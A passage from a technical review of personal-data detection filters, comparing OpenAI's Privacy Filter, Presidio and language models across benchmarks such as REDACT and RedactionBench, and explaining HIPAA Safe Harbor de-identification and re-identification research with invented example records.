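| Address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |

The filter needs little surrounding text to recognize an email address, because the @ sign identifies it. A bare string of digits could be a phone number, an order number or neither, and the filter usually doesn't flag it. This is sensible in ordinary prose but a problem for agents, because the tools they call often return values with little text around them.

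A clue helps the filter more when it comes before the sensitive data than after it. PII Eraser suggests that this bias remains from the model's original left-to-right training, even though the converted model can use text on both sides. That explanation seems plausible, but nobody has tested it.

The filter accepts plain text and has no format for conversations, so PII Eraser expects developers to filter messages one at a time. Suppose a support agent asks for a phone number and the customer replies with only the digits. If the filter gets the reply alone, it lacks the question that shows the digits are a phone number. Developers could provide that context by joining the two messages before filtering them. For database values, they could add the column's name in front of each value. Developers can give Presidio a column name for the same reason.

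Margaret wrote "the new key" before her API key, but even with a clue like that, the filter missed about three secrets in ten. A rule for the prefix "acme_live_" would catch every key in the standard format.

Clues work less well in languages other than English. When de Bourcy and colleagues put the clue first in eleven other languages, recall ranged from 71.5 percent in Turkish to 82.1 percent in Korean, compared with 95.6 percent in English. They report an overall figure of 86.3 percent elsewhere for what appear to be the same English examples, perhaps because they counted tokens in one place and passages in the other. On longer synthetic texts in 13 languages, recall ranged from 80.1 percent in Hausa to 93.1 percent in Portuguese.

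Uppala found a much larger drop for names in news and encyclopedia text, with an F1 of 39.7 percent in English but 3.8 percent in Farsi and 2.7 percent in Ukrainian. Many people in such text are probably public figures, whose names the filter should leave alone, so even a perfect version would score badly. That doesn't explain why the score was so much lower in Ukrainian than in English, and Uppala suspects that the filter lacked training data in some scripts.

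The team also tested the filter on personal data written in unusual formats or surrounded by misleading context. Recall ranged from 63.1 to 97.6 percent depending on the variation.

### Why distant definitions do not help

Sometimes the clue comes much earlier in the text. In one of the team's examples, a user explains that "marigold" will stand for their electricity account number. After a long stretch of unrelated chat, the user writes that marigold is 7281-0543-98217. The filter's recall fell as the distance between the definition and the number grew. De Bourcy and colleagues think this is probably because the training data contained too few such examples.

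The filter's design also implies a hard limit. This is an inference from the architecture and not part of OpenAI's explanation. In the first layer, a token takes in information from at most 128 tokens away. In the second, it draws on neighbours that have themselves taken in information from up to 128 tokens further on, so its reach is 256. The code in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, applies the same band in every layer, and the filter has eight layers:

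$$8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$$

A definition more than 1,024 tokens before the account number therefore can't affect the number's scores. Uppala measured about 1.4 tokens per English word, so the limit is around 730 words. The Viterbi step can't carry the definition further because it passes along only labels and scores.

More training data could improve recall within that distance but not beyond it. Recall wouldn't fall to zero, though, since the filter can recognise many account numbers by their form. It caught about 80 percent of account numbers when the text contained no clue.

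The 128,000-token window lets the filter process a very long document in one pass, but the filter cannot connect the beginning of that document to the end. An agent's context can easily run to many times 730 words. If a customer introduces a code word in the first message of a long thread, the filter cannot use that message to interpret the word in the last one.

The limit also guarantees that text more than 1,024 tokens from a card number can't change the scores the classifier gives that number. This guarantee is small, but it follows from the design and can be established without running the model, which is rare for learned filters.

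### Tests on other text

Uppala's customer-support data is closest to Margaret's ticket. On 846 synthetic English messages, the filter had a recall of 84.1 percent but a precision of only 46.2 percent, so more than half of the passages it flagged did not match a labelled item. It did well on email addresses (an F1 of 97.5 percent) and phone numbers (92.0 percent), but badly on names (39.4 percent) and postal addresses (30.4 percent).

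That result is odd because a trained model's main advantage over patterns should be detecting names. Exact-match scoring may explain part of it. Some datasets label a first name and a surname separately, so a filter that masks the full name as one passage gets no credit, even though it has exposed nothing. Uppala also found that another openly available model, XLM-RoBERTa, outperformed the filter on PII-Masking-300k after training on about 500 labelled examples from that dataset.

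Tonic.ai, by contrast, tested the filter on more than 500 real documents, including web pages, health records, contracts and call transcripts, and found precision between 77 and 85 percent. Recall was 38 percent on health records and 10 percent on web pages. Tonic.ai attributes the gap to default settings that favour precision and says the model card describes them that way. The card contains no such description, and in Uppala's tests recall was higher than precision on most collections of personal data.

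The two tests disagree partly because they use different labels. One of the misses in *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* is a tea company's address for orders. By the filter's own definitions, a company's public contact address isn't private, so leaving it visible is arguably correct. Tonic.ai's product also had a big advantage because the company had trained it on similar documents with similar labels. Still, a recall of 38 percent on health records is hard to explain by definitions alone.

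*Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* also reports weaker results from fine-tuning than those on SPY. After training on 500 labelled documents, drawn evenly from all four sources, the filter reached an F1 of 92 percent on health records. On web pages it reached only 82 percent after 10,000 documents. Training on 100 documents made almost no difference on any source. SPY's labels follow a few consistent conventions, which a model can learn from a small sample, while real web pages present personal data in far more ways.

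Priyadarshini and Ghanem tested data that mostly falls outside the eight categories. They generated documents for finance, health care and cybersecurity, each with its own definitions of sensitive data. The filter's recall was 27.0 percent for finance, 20.6 percent for health care and 53.0 percent for cybersecurity. Their own system looks up written definitions for the subject and gives them to a language model, which searches the text. Its best version caught 76.1 percent of the health care items. Precision was lower than the filter's (60.2 against 73.0 percent), and a typical setup took about five seconds per text. These drawbacks may be acceptable to a company whose definition of sensitive data changes often.

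Scores on real documents also depend on how a benchmark treats cases where reasonable people disagree. For *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) annotated 200 documents by hand, most of them based on real ones. They separated passages that a filter must always mask from those where masking depends on context. Their R-Score, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards masking the first group, ignores cleanly masked passages in the second, and penalises masking anything else.

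The filter scored 0.58, ahead of the best model from the GLiNER family (0.47) and behind frontier language models with editing tools (0.71). When 85 people did part of the same task, they masked 89.4 percent of the mandatory passages but only 47.7 percent of the contextual ones. Some people masked nearly all of the contextual passages and others hardly any, so no fixed list of categories could satisfy both groups.

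In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) ran the filter on hospital notes at its default settings and found that a de-identification model built for clinical text had higher recall.

### Fixed policy, no guarantee

de Bourcy and colleagues state that the filter is not "an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee". They present it as one layer among several and recommend that users test it on their own text before relying on it. For medical, legal, financial, personnel, educational and government work, they also advise keeping human review.

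Users can't change Privacy Filter's label policy at run time. If the software company decides that project code names are sensitive, it can add a list of them to Presidio the same day. To make Privacy Filter detect them, the company needs labelled examples and a training run. It can ignore categories it doesn't want, because the output gives the category of each passage, but it can't add a category or redefine "private" without more training.

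Some people have already retrained the filter for this reason. OpenMed's *privacy-filter-nemotron* has 55 categories, including medical record numbers and US Social Security numbers, which gives it 221 labels. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally and has trained one that labels public and private addresses separately. PII Eraser found two unreleased category lists in the published code, one of which splits identifiers into government, health, employment and other types.

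At the end of August 2026, OpenAI's *privacy-filter* repository still held the April weights. A new edition of the model card, dated August 20, contains the same figures that OpenAI (2026) published with the release. These figures apply only to the original weights, so anyone who retrains the filter has to measure its recall and precision again.

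## Rules and models on the same tests

Presidio's 100 percent on résumés and the Privacy Filter's 98 percent on PII-Masking-300k come from different tests, so they can't be compared. REDACT, a benchmark that Vats and colleagues built at the software company ServiceNow, tested both detectors and three others on the same 1,000 records. Presidio came last and did worst on the data that the benchmark classifies as most sensitive. This is mostly because of which types of data Presidio looks for, and much less because of any general weakness of rules.

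### What REDACT contains

The full benchmark has 13,427 synthetic records with 324,078 labelled items of 51 types, in 25 languages. Four people, working with Claude Opus 4.6, first listed 4,127 forms that such items can take. A language model then wrote each record to a specification with nine properties, including language, subject area and format (such as an email, chat transcript, JSON record or log entry). Covering every combination would have taken nearly 11 million records, so the researchers planned a much smaller set in which every pair of values occurs at least once. After they removed faulty records, 98.2 percent of the pairs remained.

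Each label also records whether the item is complete ("John Smith"), partial ("J. Smith") or obfuscated ("[NAME]"). Another field gives one of three sensitivity tiers. The top tier has nine types, which are religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, trade union membership, crime, medical information, allergies and date of birth. Names, card numbers, passport numbers and passwords are in the middle tier, and cities and job titles are in the lowest. In Margaret's ticket, her brother's dialysis would be in the top tier and her card number in the middle one.

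The 1,000 test records include 40 in each language. Besides Presidio and the Privacy Filter, Vats and colleagues tested GLiNER, an open model that searches for whatever types of data the user names, and two general language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main scoring, a detection counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled item of the same type.

| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact boundaries | Recall, top tier |
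|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 19.5% | 14.5% | 7% |
| GLiNER | 32.0% | 29.3% | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 51.2% | 17.1% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.7% | 55.8% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.6% | 60.2% | 77% |

Presidio caught 23 percent of the items in the lowest tier but only 7 percent in the top one. The other four detectors had their highest recall in the top tier. Presidio caught 23 percent of complete mentions, 2 percent of partial ones and 7 percent of obfuscated ones. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 78 and 84 percent of the partial mentions but a smaller share of the obfuscated ones.

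Even the best model missed 23 percent of the items in the top tier. If it missed each item independently, a record with three such items would have a 54 percent chance of exposing at least one.

Some of the misses are harmless, though. A filter that ignores "[NAME]" leaks nothing, because the name has already been removed. But the obfuscated group also includes text with simulated scanning errors, such as a 0 in place of an O, which people can still read. The top tier also has harmless misses, because it includes mentions that reveal nothing about anyone, such as the word "religion" in a company policy. If those count towards recall, a filter loses points for rightly ignoring them.

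### Types and languages outside Presidio's range

Presidio can't detect types of data it has no recogniser for, and REDACT contains many of them. Vats and colleagues also calculated an F1 that gives all 51 types equal weight, and Presidio scored 6.3 percent. That is about what it would score if it detected three types perfectly and missed the other 48 entirely.

The two general language models had more help, because their prompts included worked examples and an explanation of the categories that Article 9 of the GDPR protects, such as health and religion. A company could also help Presidio by adding a list of religions and political parties, which would take an afternoon and would catch "Religion: Catholic", one of the benchmark's examples. The list wouldn't do much to catch illnesses that people describe in their own words.

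Language also handicaps Presidio, which works in English by default, because 960 of the 1,000 records are in other languages or at least use other scripts and national formats. Vats and colleagues describe no separate set-up for each language. Uppala ran default Presidio on eight English test sets and measured exact-boundary F1 scores between 27 and 50 percent. Uppala also tested Presidio on customer-support messages, using a spaCy model for the right language. It scored 43.0 percent in English, 41.4 in French, 36.7 in German and 36.6 in Spanish, so a suitable model seems to prevent scores from collapsing in other languages, at least major European ones.

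Better configuration would therefore raise Presidio's score in REDACT, perhaps by a lot. But it might not change the ranking, since Presidio came last in all 25 languages, including English.

### Text written by a language model

Vats and colleagues note that the generator, which had to include particular items in each record, may have expressed them in ways that other language models easily recognise. Generated text tends to use distinctive words for religion, health and sexual orientation, while a real customer might write that her brother is "on the machine three days a week". Models from the same companies also helped to make the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the patterns, GPT-4o-mini repaired faulty records, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also a detector, was one of three judges of the records' quality.

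The researchers have not measured whether the detectors would rank the same way on real text. RedactionBench, the hand-annotated benchmark with many real documents, gives some evidence that they would. Brynjólfsson and colleagues compared models with people on 48 of its documents. GPT-5.4 had an R-Score of 0.81, the Privacy Filter 0.64 and the best GLiNER model 0.56. The human participants' combined choices scored 0.77. The models rank in the same order as in REDACT, but language models supplied much of the invented personal data in these documents too, and Presidio was not tested.

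Synthetic text does not always favour general language models. In Uppala's tests, GPT-4o had an F1 of 70.2 percent on SPY's medical questions, against 46.4 percent for the Privacy Filter. On PII-Masking-300k, which is also synthetic, GPT-4o scored 54.3 percent and the filter 85.5 percent. The large gap between Presidio and the language models in REDACT is probably real, but the 77 percent recall may overstate recall on what real people write about their health.

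### Weak agreement on the tiers

Two people checked 510 of REDACT's labels, ten for each type. They agreed on the tiers 90.5 percent of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.25. That is poor on the usual scales and seems to undermine any finding about the "most sensitive" data.

Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

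$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

With $p_o = 0.905$ and $\kappa = 0.25$, the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is about 0.87. Two people agree that often by chance only if both give the same answer about 93 percent of the time. They can't have put 93 percent of the items in one tier, because the sample contained ten items of each type and the types are spread over three tiers. They were most likely judging whether each existing tier label was right, and usually said yes. On this reading, the low kappa means that they seldom agreed on which labels were wrong, not that they couldn't distinguish types of data such as religion and city.

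Brynjólfsson and colleagues found the same statistical effect. Participants in their study usually masked the mandatory passages, yet a similar measure of agreement for those passages was only 0.07. Such measures can be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because the answers vary so little.

The tier labels still have problems. Three language models rated the quality of the records, and all three gave the tier labels their lowest or nearly lowest marks, between 5.8 and 6.9 out of 10. The two people disagreed on about 48 of the 510 items. Only about 90 items were of top-tier types, so if nearly all the disagreements were among them, more than half of that tier would be in dispute.

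The Privacy Filter's 57 percent is also hard to explain, because the filter has no category for eight of the nine top-tier types. Vats and colleagues say that much of its recall there came from its broad labels for IDs and account numbers, but their own rules put IDs and account numbers in the middle tier. Either some tier labels break those rules, or the conversion from the filter's 8 categories to the benchmark's 51 types was too generous.

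Presidio's failure doesn't depend on the tiers, because it also scored near zero on the individual types that Article 9 covers, and the checkers accepted 99.1 percent of the type labels. The claim that the stakes are highest where Presidio fails does depend on the tiers. That claim is reasonable as a view of privacy law, but for a company worried about theft, a password matters more than a customer's date of birth, and REDACT puts passwords in the middle tier.

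### Why one detector gets so many scores

Presidio came last in REDACT but first in *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), a benchmark from two months earlier. *PIIBench* merged ten public datasets into one collection with 48 types and tested eight systems on 1,398 records. Presidio had an F1 of 13.9 percent. The other seven systems, none of them a general-purpose chatbot model, scored between 4 and 9 percent.

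| Test | What counts as a match | Presidio F1 | Privacy Filter F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppala, PII-Masking-300k | Exact boundaries | 43.1% | 85.5% |
| Uppala, customer support | Exact boundaries | 43.0% | 59.6% |
| Uppala, SPY medical | Exact boundaries | 27.3% | 46.4% |
| Vats and colleagues | Same type, any overlap | 19.5% | 51.2% |
| Vats and colleagues | Same type, exact boundaries | 14.5% | 17.1% |
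| Jha | Same type, exact boundaries | 13.9% | not tested |

The rules for matching detections to labels explain some of this. Suppose a text contains "Margaret Okafor, 14 Hill Road, Leeds", and a benchmark labels the first name, surname, street and city as four items. A filter masks the whole name as one passage and the whole address as another, which hides all four items. Under exact matching, this counts as four missed items and two false detections, so the filter's F1 is zero. If any overlap counts as a match, and the benchmark treats a first name and a full name as the same type, its F1 is 100 percent.

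REDACT labels every full name three times, as a full name, a first name and a surname. Overlapping labels like these probably help explain why the Privacy Filter's score falls from 51.2 to 17.1 percent, below GLiNER's, when boundaries have to be exact. Exact boundaries matter much less for hiding a name than for extracting it for use by another program.

The choice of labels has at least as large an effect. The most common type in PIIBench's test is accounting tags from company filings, such as revenue and assets, which make up 873 of the 3,383 items. Organisations, companies and miscellaneous names add another 459. A perfect detector of personal data would ignore nearly all of these items, so its recall could hardly exceed 61 percent.

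Jha also had to fit more than 80 label names into 48 types. The type for people includes age, height and eye colour as well as names, while a separate type called "name" holds the names from two of the datasets. A detector that correctly labels one of those names as a person is therefore marked wrong twice, once for a false detection and once for a miss.

Some of the scores are so low that the conversion is probably at fault. One model, Piiranha, was trained on a dataset that supplies almost a quarter of PIIBench's records, yet its recall was under 4 percent. Jha attributes this to the variety of the other sources, which can't explain poor results on the familiar quarter. Another model was trained on the company filings and correctly identified only about 72 items in the entire test. Jha also lists international bank account numbers as a type that Presidio doesn't cover, although Uppala names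 a built-in recogniser for them. PIIBench is good evidence that the ten datasets have incompatible labels, but it is nearly useless for measuring how much personal data Presidio would miss.

In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin of Cisco (2026) isolated the effect of labels by scoring the same output from four detectors against both the original labels and labels that GPT-5 Mini had produced from detailed written definitions. For social security numbers in a dataset covering eight languages, their own detector's recall was 92.3 percent on the new labels and 23.7 percent on the old ones.

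Most of the disputed labels were on strings without any clue to their meaning. For example, the original dataset labels "YV9022888" as a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" Hsu and Berlin dropped that label because their definitions require some evidence. Across five types of number, a word naming the type, such as "passport", appeared in 54.2 percent of the texts labelled in both sets but in only 0.24 percent of those labelled only in the original. Two newer models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, reviewed a sample of these disagreements and agreed with the new labels about 70 percent of the time. The rest included strings in recognisable foreign formats, such as a Swiss social security number.

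Recall for email addresses barely changed, staying at 98 percent or more for every detector under both sets. Disagreement is greatest for numbers that need context, where a pattern and a written definition can give opposite answers. Hsu and Berlin's definition excludes the number in "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" and includes the one in "My credit card number ends in $4327". Presidio's card rule flags the first number, because it passes the checksum, and misses the four digits in the second example.

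Results also vary between tests of similar material. On legal and medical text, *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports a recall of 64 to 67 percent for the Privacy Filter, while Uppala measured about 82 percent on SPY's legal and medical questions. On the small synthetic test that comes with the filter, *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports an F1 of only 58.7 percent, with dates causing 44.5 percent of the false positives. A company choosing a filter would learn more from testing filters on a few hundred of its own labelled messages than from any of these scores.

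### Combining patterns with a language model

REDACT tested detectors one at a time, but most companies can run several together. The résumé study showed that adding name recognition to patterns catches names that the patterns miss. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested RECAP, a more ambitious combination that uses regular expressions and GPT-4o to detect more than 300 types of data in 13 regional language varieties, including Finnish, Hindi and Brazilian Portuguese.

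RECAP works in three phases. First, patterns written for each country find structured data such as national ID numbers, while GPT-4o finds names, addresses, usernames and passwords. Many ID numbers fit several patterns, so in the second phase GPT-4o uses the surrounding text to pick one label. The third phase removes detections that lie inside a longer one, such as the "24" in "24 Lincoln Avenue" mislabeled as an age. GPT-4o also checks short numbers that might be ages or card security codes, and RECAP drops those that make no sense in context.

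The team tested RECAP on about 1,500 texts that experts had written and filled with synthetic personal data. The scores are weighted averages across the 13 varieties, and a detection counted as correct only if its boundaries were exact.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NER models | 39.5% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 79.5% | 43.7% | 55.8% |
| RECAP | 72.9% | 60.5% | 65.7% |

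The comparison with NER is weak because the NER models recognise only general types such as people, places and organisations. Rajgarhia and colleagues acknowledge that the label sets differ. In Swedish, the NER model's recall was 81.0 percent on 253 items, while RECAP's was 69.2 percent on 1,615. NER also had higher recall in Vietnamese, again on far fewer items. The NER results for Brazilian and European Portuguese are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

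GPT-4o alone is a fairer comparison because it had to find the same items as RECAP in most of the varieties. RECAP found many more of them, with somewhat lower precision. Adding patterns to a model was not enough to produce this gain. After the first phase, RECAP's F1 was 51.1 percent, lower than GPT-4o's on its own. It rose to 58.5 percent when GPT-4o resolved the conflicting labels and to 65.7 percent after the third phase.

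So the patterns found more candidates, and the model then had to sort through them. GPT-4o might also have improved without the patterns if it had been able to check its first answer. The experiment can't rule this out, because the model on its own got only one prompt. Newer models might also need the patterns less.

How a hybrid combines rules and a model also affects which detections it can guarantee. If the model can add detections but never remove a rule's match, the hybrid catches everything the rules would catch alone. RECAP mostly follows this design, since GPT-4o can veto only ages and security codes. For large volumes of text, Hsu and Berlin suggest the opposite order, in which a small model scans everything and slower checks run only on what it flags. Their detector takes about 20 milliseconds per input, compared with 174 for the Privacy Filter on the same hardware. However, a card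 number that the model misses never reaches the checksum, so this order loses the rule's guarantee.

### Logs, tool results and newer models

None of these benchmarks uses real agent traffic (the tool results, logs and emails that a working agent reads), and no public benchmark appears to. REDACT includes log entries, JSON records and support tickets, but a language model wrote them. Brynjólfsson and colleagues wanted real logs for RedactionBench but found only harmless content in every public collection, so they generated logs, terminal sessions and code instead. They rejected the Enron emails, a large archive from the bankrupt energy company, because the messages are short and seldom sensitive.

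Other projects come close. *RedacBench* (2026) uses the Enron emails, along with Hillary Clinton's declassified emails and student essays. *WebPII* (2026) covers personal data in what computer-use agents see on screen. Hsu and Berlin set their detectors' thresholds on 100,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, allowing false alarms in at most 0.1 percent of conversations for each type of data. This is a useful check on false alarms, but a chat with a person looks very different from the output of a billing tool.

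RedactionBench's generated files are the best available indication of how detectors handle machine-written text. These are average R-Scores, with financial documents for comparison:

| Format | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Code | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Terminal sessions | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Logs | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

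All three did worst on logs. On code, the Privacy Filter beat both much larger models, perhaps because its training covered secrets. A coding agent reads mostly code, terminal output and logs, so scores on ordinary documents poorly predict how well a filter would protect it.

General-purpose language models from late 2026 also appear to have no published scores on these tests. The ones tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, came out in the first half of the year or earlier. Newer models would very likely miss less sensitive data.

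## Health records and the HIPAA list of identifiers

Much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from different definitions of personal data, but for medical records in the United States, the law supplies one. The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, lets hospitals and insurers share health data freely once they have de-identified it. They can either remove everything on a fixed list, a method called Safe Harbor, or have a qualified person determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, which is called Expert Determination. Safe Harbor resembles a rule-based filter because anyone can read the criterion in advance, while Expert Determination is closer to a learned filter because somebody has to assess the result on the data in question.

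HIPAA applies to health care providers, health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims, and contractors who handle data for them. It almost certainly doesn't cover Margaret's remark about her brother in a ticket to a software company, though it does cover a hospital's file on his dialysis.

### The list and the expert

eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* gives the wording of both routes in section 164.514(b) of Title 45 of the federal regulations. Safe Harbor requires an organisation to remove 18 types of identifier: names, places smaller than a state, dates more exact than a year, phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses, IP addresses, full-face photographs, biometric data such as fingerprints, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers, health plan numbers, account numbers, licence numbers, vehicle numbers,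 device numbers, and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The list covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members too. The organisation must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify a patient.

Patterns and column names can find many of these items, but not the eighteenth. HHS, the US health department, gives the occupation "current President of State University" as an example of an identifying characteristic. Whether a characteristic is unique depends on facts outside the record, so nobody can write a complete pattern for it, and Safe Harbor can't be applied purely mechanically.

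Under Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could use the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, to identify a patient. The expert must document the methods and results. HHS requires no particular degree and sets no numerical limit on the risk.

According to HHS, an expert considers whether a record is distinctive, whether another source links the same details to names, and whether anyone could match the two. The answer can depend on where the patients live. When HHS wrote its guidance, voter lists, a common source of names, were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin. Some experts set an expiry date on their findings because computing power and public data change.

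Other authorities set numerical limits. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a risk threshold of 0.09 from Ontario's privacy commissioner, and *PrivMeSA* (2026) cites a policy of suppressing counts of fewer than 11 patients from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. These limits are nearly the same, because someone who picks at random from 11 possible patients has a 1 in 11 chance of being right, or about 0.09.

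### One note under Safe Harbor

Suppose a hospital has this (invented) note:

> Dorothy Vance, 93 (born 14 March 1933, record no. 5520817), of Valentine, Nebraska 69201. Retired teacher, first taught in 1953. Came in on 3 August 2026 with a broken hip after her horse threw her. Daughter Elaine (402-555-0148) says she stopped taking her sertraline in June. Dr. Patel will operate tomorrow.

| In the note | Under Safe Harbor | Reason |
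|---|---|---|
| Dorothy Vance, Elaine | Remove | Names of the patient and a relative |
| 93, born 14 March 1933 | "90 or older", "born in or before 1936" | All ages over 89 go into one category |
| 3 August 2026, June | "2026", remove the month | Only the year of an event can stay |
| Valentine, Nebraska 69201 | "Nebraska", "000" | The ZIP area has too few people |
| First taught in 1953 | Remove the year | It implies an age over 89 |
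| Record and phone numbers | Remove | Both are on the list |
| Dr. Patel | Can stay | The list doesn't cover clinicians |

This text remains:

> [Name], 90 or older (born in or before 1936), of Nebraska, ZIP code 000. Retired teacher. Came in during 2026 with a broken hip after her horse threw her. Daughter says she stopped taking her sertraline. Dr. Patel will operate tomorrow.

Safe Harbor normally lets years stay, but it requires removing any year that reveals an age of 90 or more. The year 1953 does so here, because anyone who was at least 18 when she began teaching that year is now at least 90. A simple date pattern that keeps all years would miss it.

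The ZIP code rule has a small flaw. An organisation can keep the first three digits if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people, and must otherwise change them to 000. HHS lists 17 prefixes that must be changed, based on the 2000 census, and 692 is the only one in Nebraska. Because the rule allows the state name to stay, anyone with the list can turn "Nebraska, 000" back into 692 and learn that Dorothy lives in an area with at most 20,000 people.

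If a note describes a woman of 90 or more who broke her hip when a horse threw her, her neighbours would recognise her. They would also learn that she had been taking sertraline, an antidepressant, and could guess that she had been treated for depression or anxiety. The note would probably pass Safe Harbor unless the local paper had reported the accident and the hospital knew about the report. In that case it would fail, because HHS treats awareness of a publicised rare event as actual knowledge.

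### What the list guarantees

Once a note meets the standard, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts what anyone does with it. The hospital can sell the note or put it in the context of any company's agent without an agreement about how the recipient will use it. An auditor can also check the hospital's procedure item by item, except for the open-ended eighteenth type of identifier.

A patient may still be identifiable from records that meet Safe Harbor. HHS says the remaining risk under both de-identification routes is very small but "not zero". It also says that knowing about re-identification studies doesn't amount to actual knowledge, because a hospital needn't presume that every recipient has the researchers' abilities. A hospital that knows about the studies can therefore still rely on the list. This keeps the records' legal status predictable, but that status can stay the same while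 the real risk grows.

The guarantee also depends on finding the identifiers. HHS makes no exception for free text, so an organisation must remove anything on the list that is recognisable there as an identifier. If a note contains only the words "Newark, NJ", and nothing shows whether the patient lives there or had a car accident there, the words can stay.

Safe Harbor lets a hospital mask records reversibly by giving each patient a code and keeping the key, as long as the code doesn't come from information about the patient. The code can be a random number but not the patient's initials. It also can't be a hash of the name (a scrambled string produced by a fixed formula) if the formula uses no secret key. Anyone could run a list of names through the same formula and look for matches. An expert can approve a hash with a secret key under Expert Determination.

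### Finding identifiers in clinical notes

If a filter leaves "Vance" in the note, it has missed an identifier, and a better detector would fix that. A better detector would not help when the filter has removed everything on the list and a reader can still infer from the remaining text that the patient is Dorothy, or that she has depression.

Trained models now detect identifiers in clinical notes fairly well, though the results depend on the hospital. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* tested several models on records from one medical centre. Microsoft's Azure de-identification service had a recall of 95.0 percent and a precision of 92.8 percent, which approached the performance of clinicians. AnonCAT, which the researchers had fine-tuned, had a higher precision (97.8 percent) but a recall of only 85.0 percent. GPT-4, now an old model, reached an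 F1 of 89.8 percent with ten examples in its prompt.

Even the best of these missed one identifier in 20, and the wording of Safe Harbor doesn't allow for a miss rate. Under Expert Determination, an expert can include the miss rate in the risk estimate, so this method seems to suit learned filters better.

A filter that works well at one hospital may not work well at another. Burkin cites a model trained on i2b2, a widely used set of annotated hospital records, that found only 39 percent of the names in another collection of nursing notes, while tools that looked names up in dictionaries found 97 percent. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that language models given prompts for a particular institution found identifiers that both the existing systems and the human reference labels had missed.

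A filter can also score high because the test covers only a few kinds of identifiers. *Morpheus* (2026), which describes a system for Greek clinical text, discusses a test in which Llama-3 70B removed 99.2 percent of the identifying characters from 250 German clinical letters. That test counted only the patient's name, date of birth, identifier and address. It left out dates of care and the identifiers of institutions, which made up 254 of the 271 items that the Greek system missed. A filter would have to remove dates of care to meet the Safe Harbor standard.

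*Morpheus* also argues that a privacy control must be deterministic so that someone can validate it once and then rely on it. But a deterministic model can still miss names in new notes.

Removing too much can damage a record. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a review of language models for de-identification, warns that redaction can change clinically relevant facts. For example, a model that mistakes "Parkinson" for a surname would delete a diagnosis.

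### Identifying people from what remains

Latanya Sweeney's classic work from 2000 influenced the design of Safe Harbor. Sweeney linked medical data without names to public records and identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts. Sweeney also estimated that sex, full birth date and five-digit ZIP code together single out 87 percent of Americans. HHS uses a more cautious figure, over 50 percent. With only the year of birth and three digits of the ZIP code, HHS puts the share at about 0.04 percent, which is still more than 100,000 people.

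The 0.04 percent estimate applies to an attacker who has only those three facts. IntuitionLabs reports that in a later field study, Sweeney correctly named 25 percent of the participants in a data set that complied with Safe Harbor. The risk therefore depends heavily on what else the data contains, and clinical notes contain many other details.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested this on 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large New York hospital. They removed identifiers with Philter, an open tool that relies mainly on rules. Then they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the ZIP code had above-median income, and the year and month of the note. They tested the model on patients whose notes were not in the training data.

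BERT recovered the patient's sex with over 99.7 percent accuracy. Safe Harbor doesn't require removing a patient's sex or the year, so the results for boroughs are more informative. Jiang and colleagues measured them by AUC, which is roughly the chance that the model ranks someone from a given borough above someone from elsewhere, so guessing scores 50 percent. The model scored 82.8 percent on the original notes and 78.4 percent after Philter had removed the identifiers. With only the diagnosis, it scored 58.6 percent.

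Any identifiers that Philter missed would have helped the model, so they may account for part of the 78.4 percent. The diagnosis result is much weaker, but it is clearer evidence of inference.

The researchers then used the six predictions to search a database of patients and picked one person at random from those who matched. The chance of success was

$$P(\text{correct person}) = P(\text{patient is in the group}) \times \frac{1}{\text{size of the group}}$$

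For instance, if the group contains 30 people and includes the right patient 10 percent of the time, the attacker has about a 0.33 percent chance of identifying the patient. The attacker can accept several values for a fact, such as "Brooklyn or Queens", which makes the group larger but also more likely to include the patient. Jiang and colleagues tried every combination of such settings. The best one identified 0.34 percent of patients, or about 1 in 300, compared with 0.0091 percent for an attacker who always guessed the most common values.

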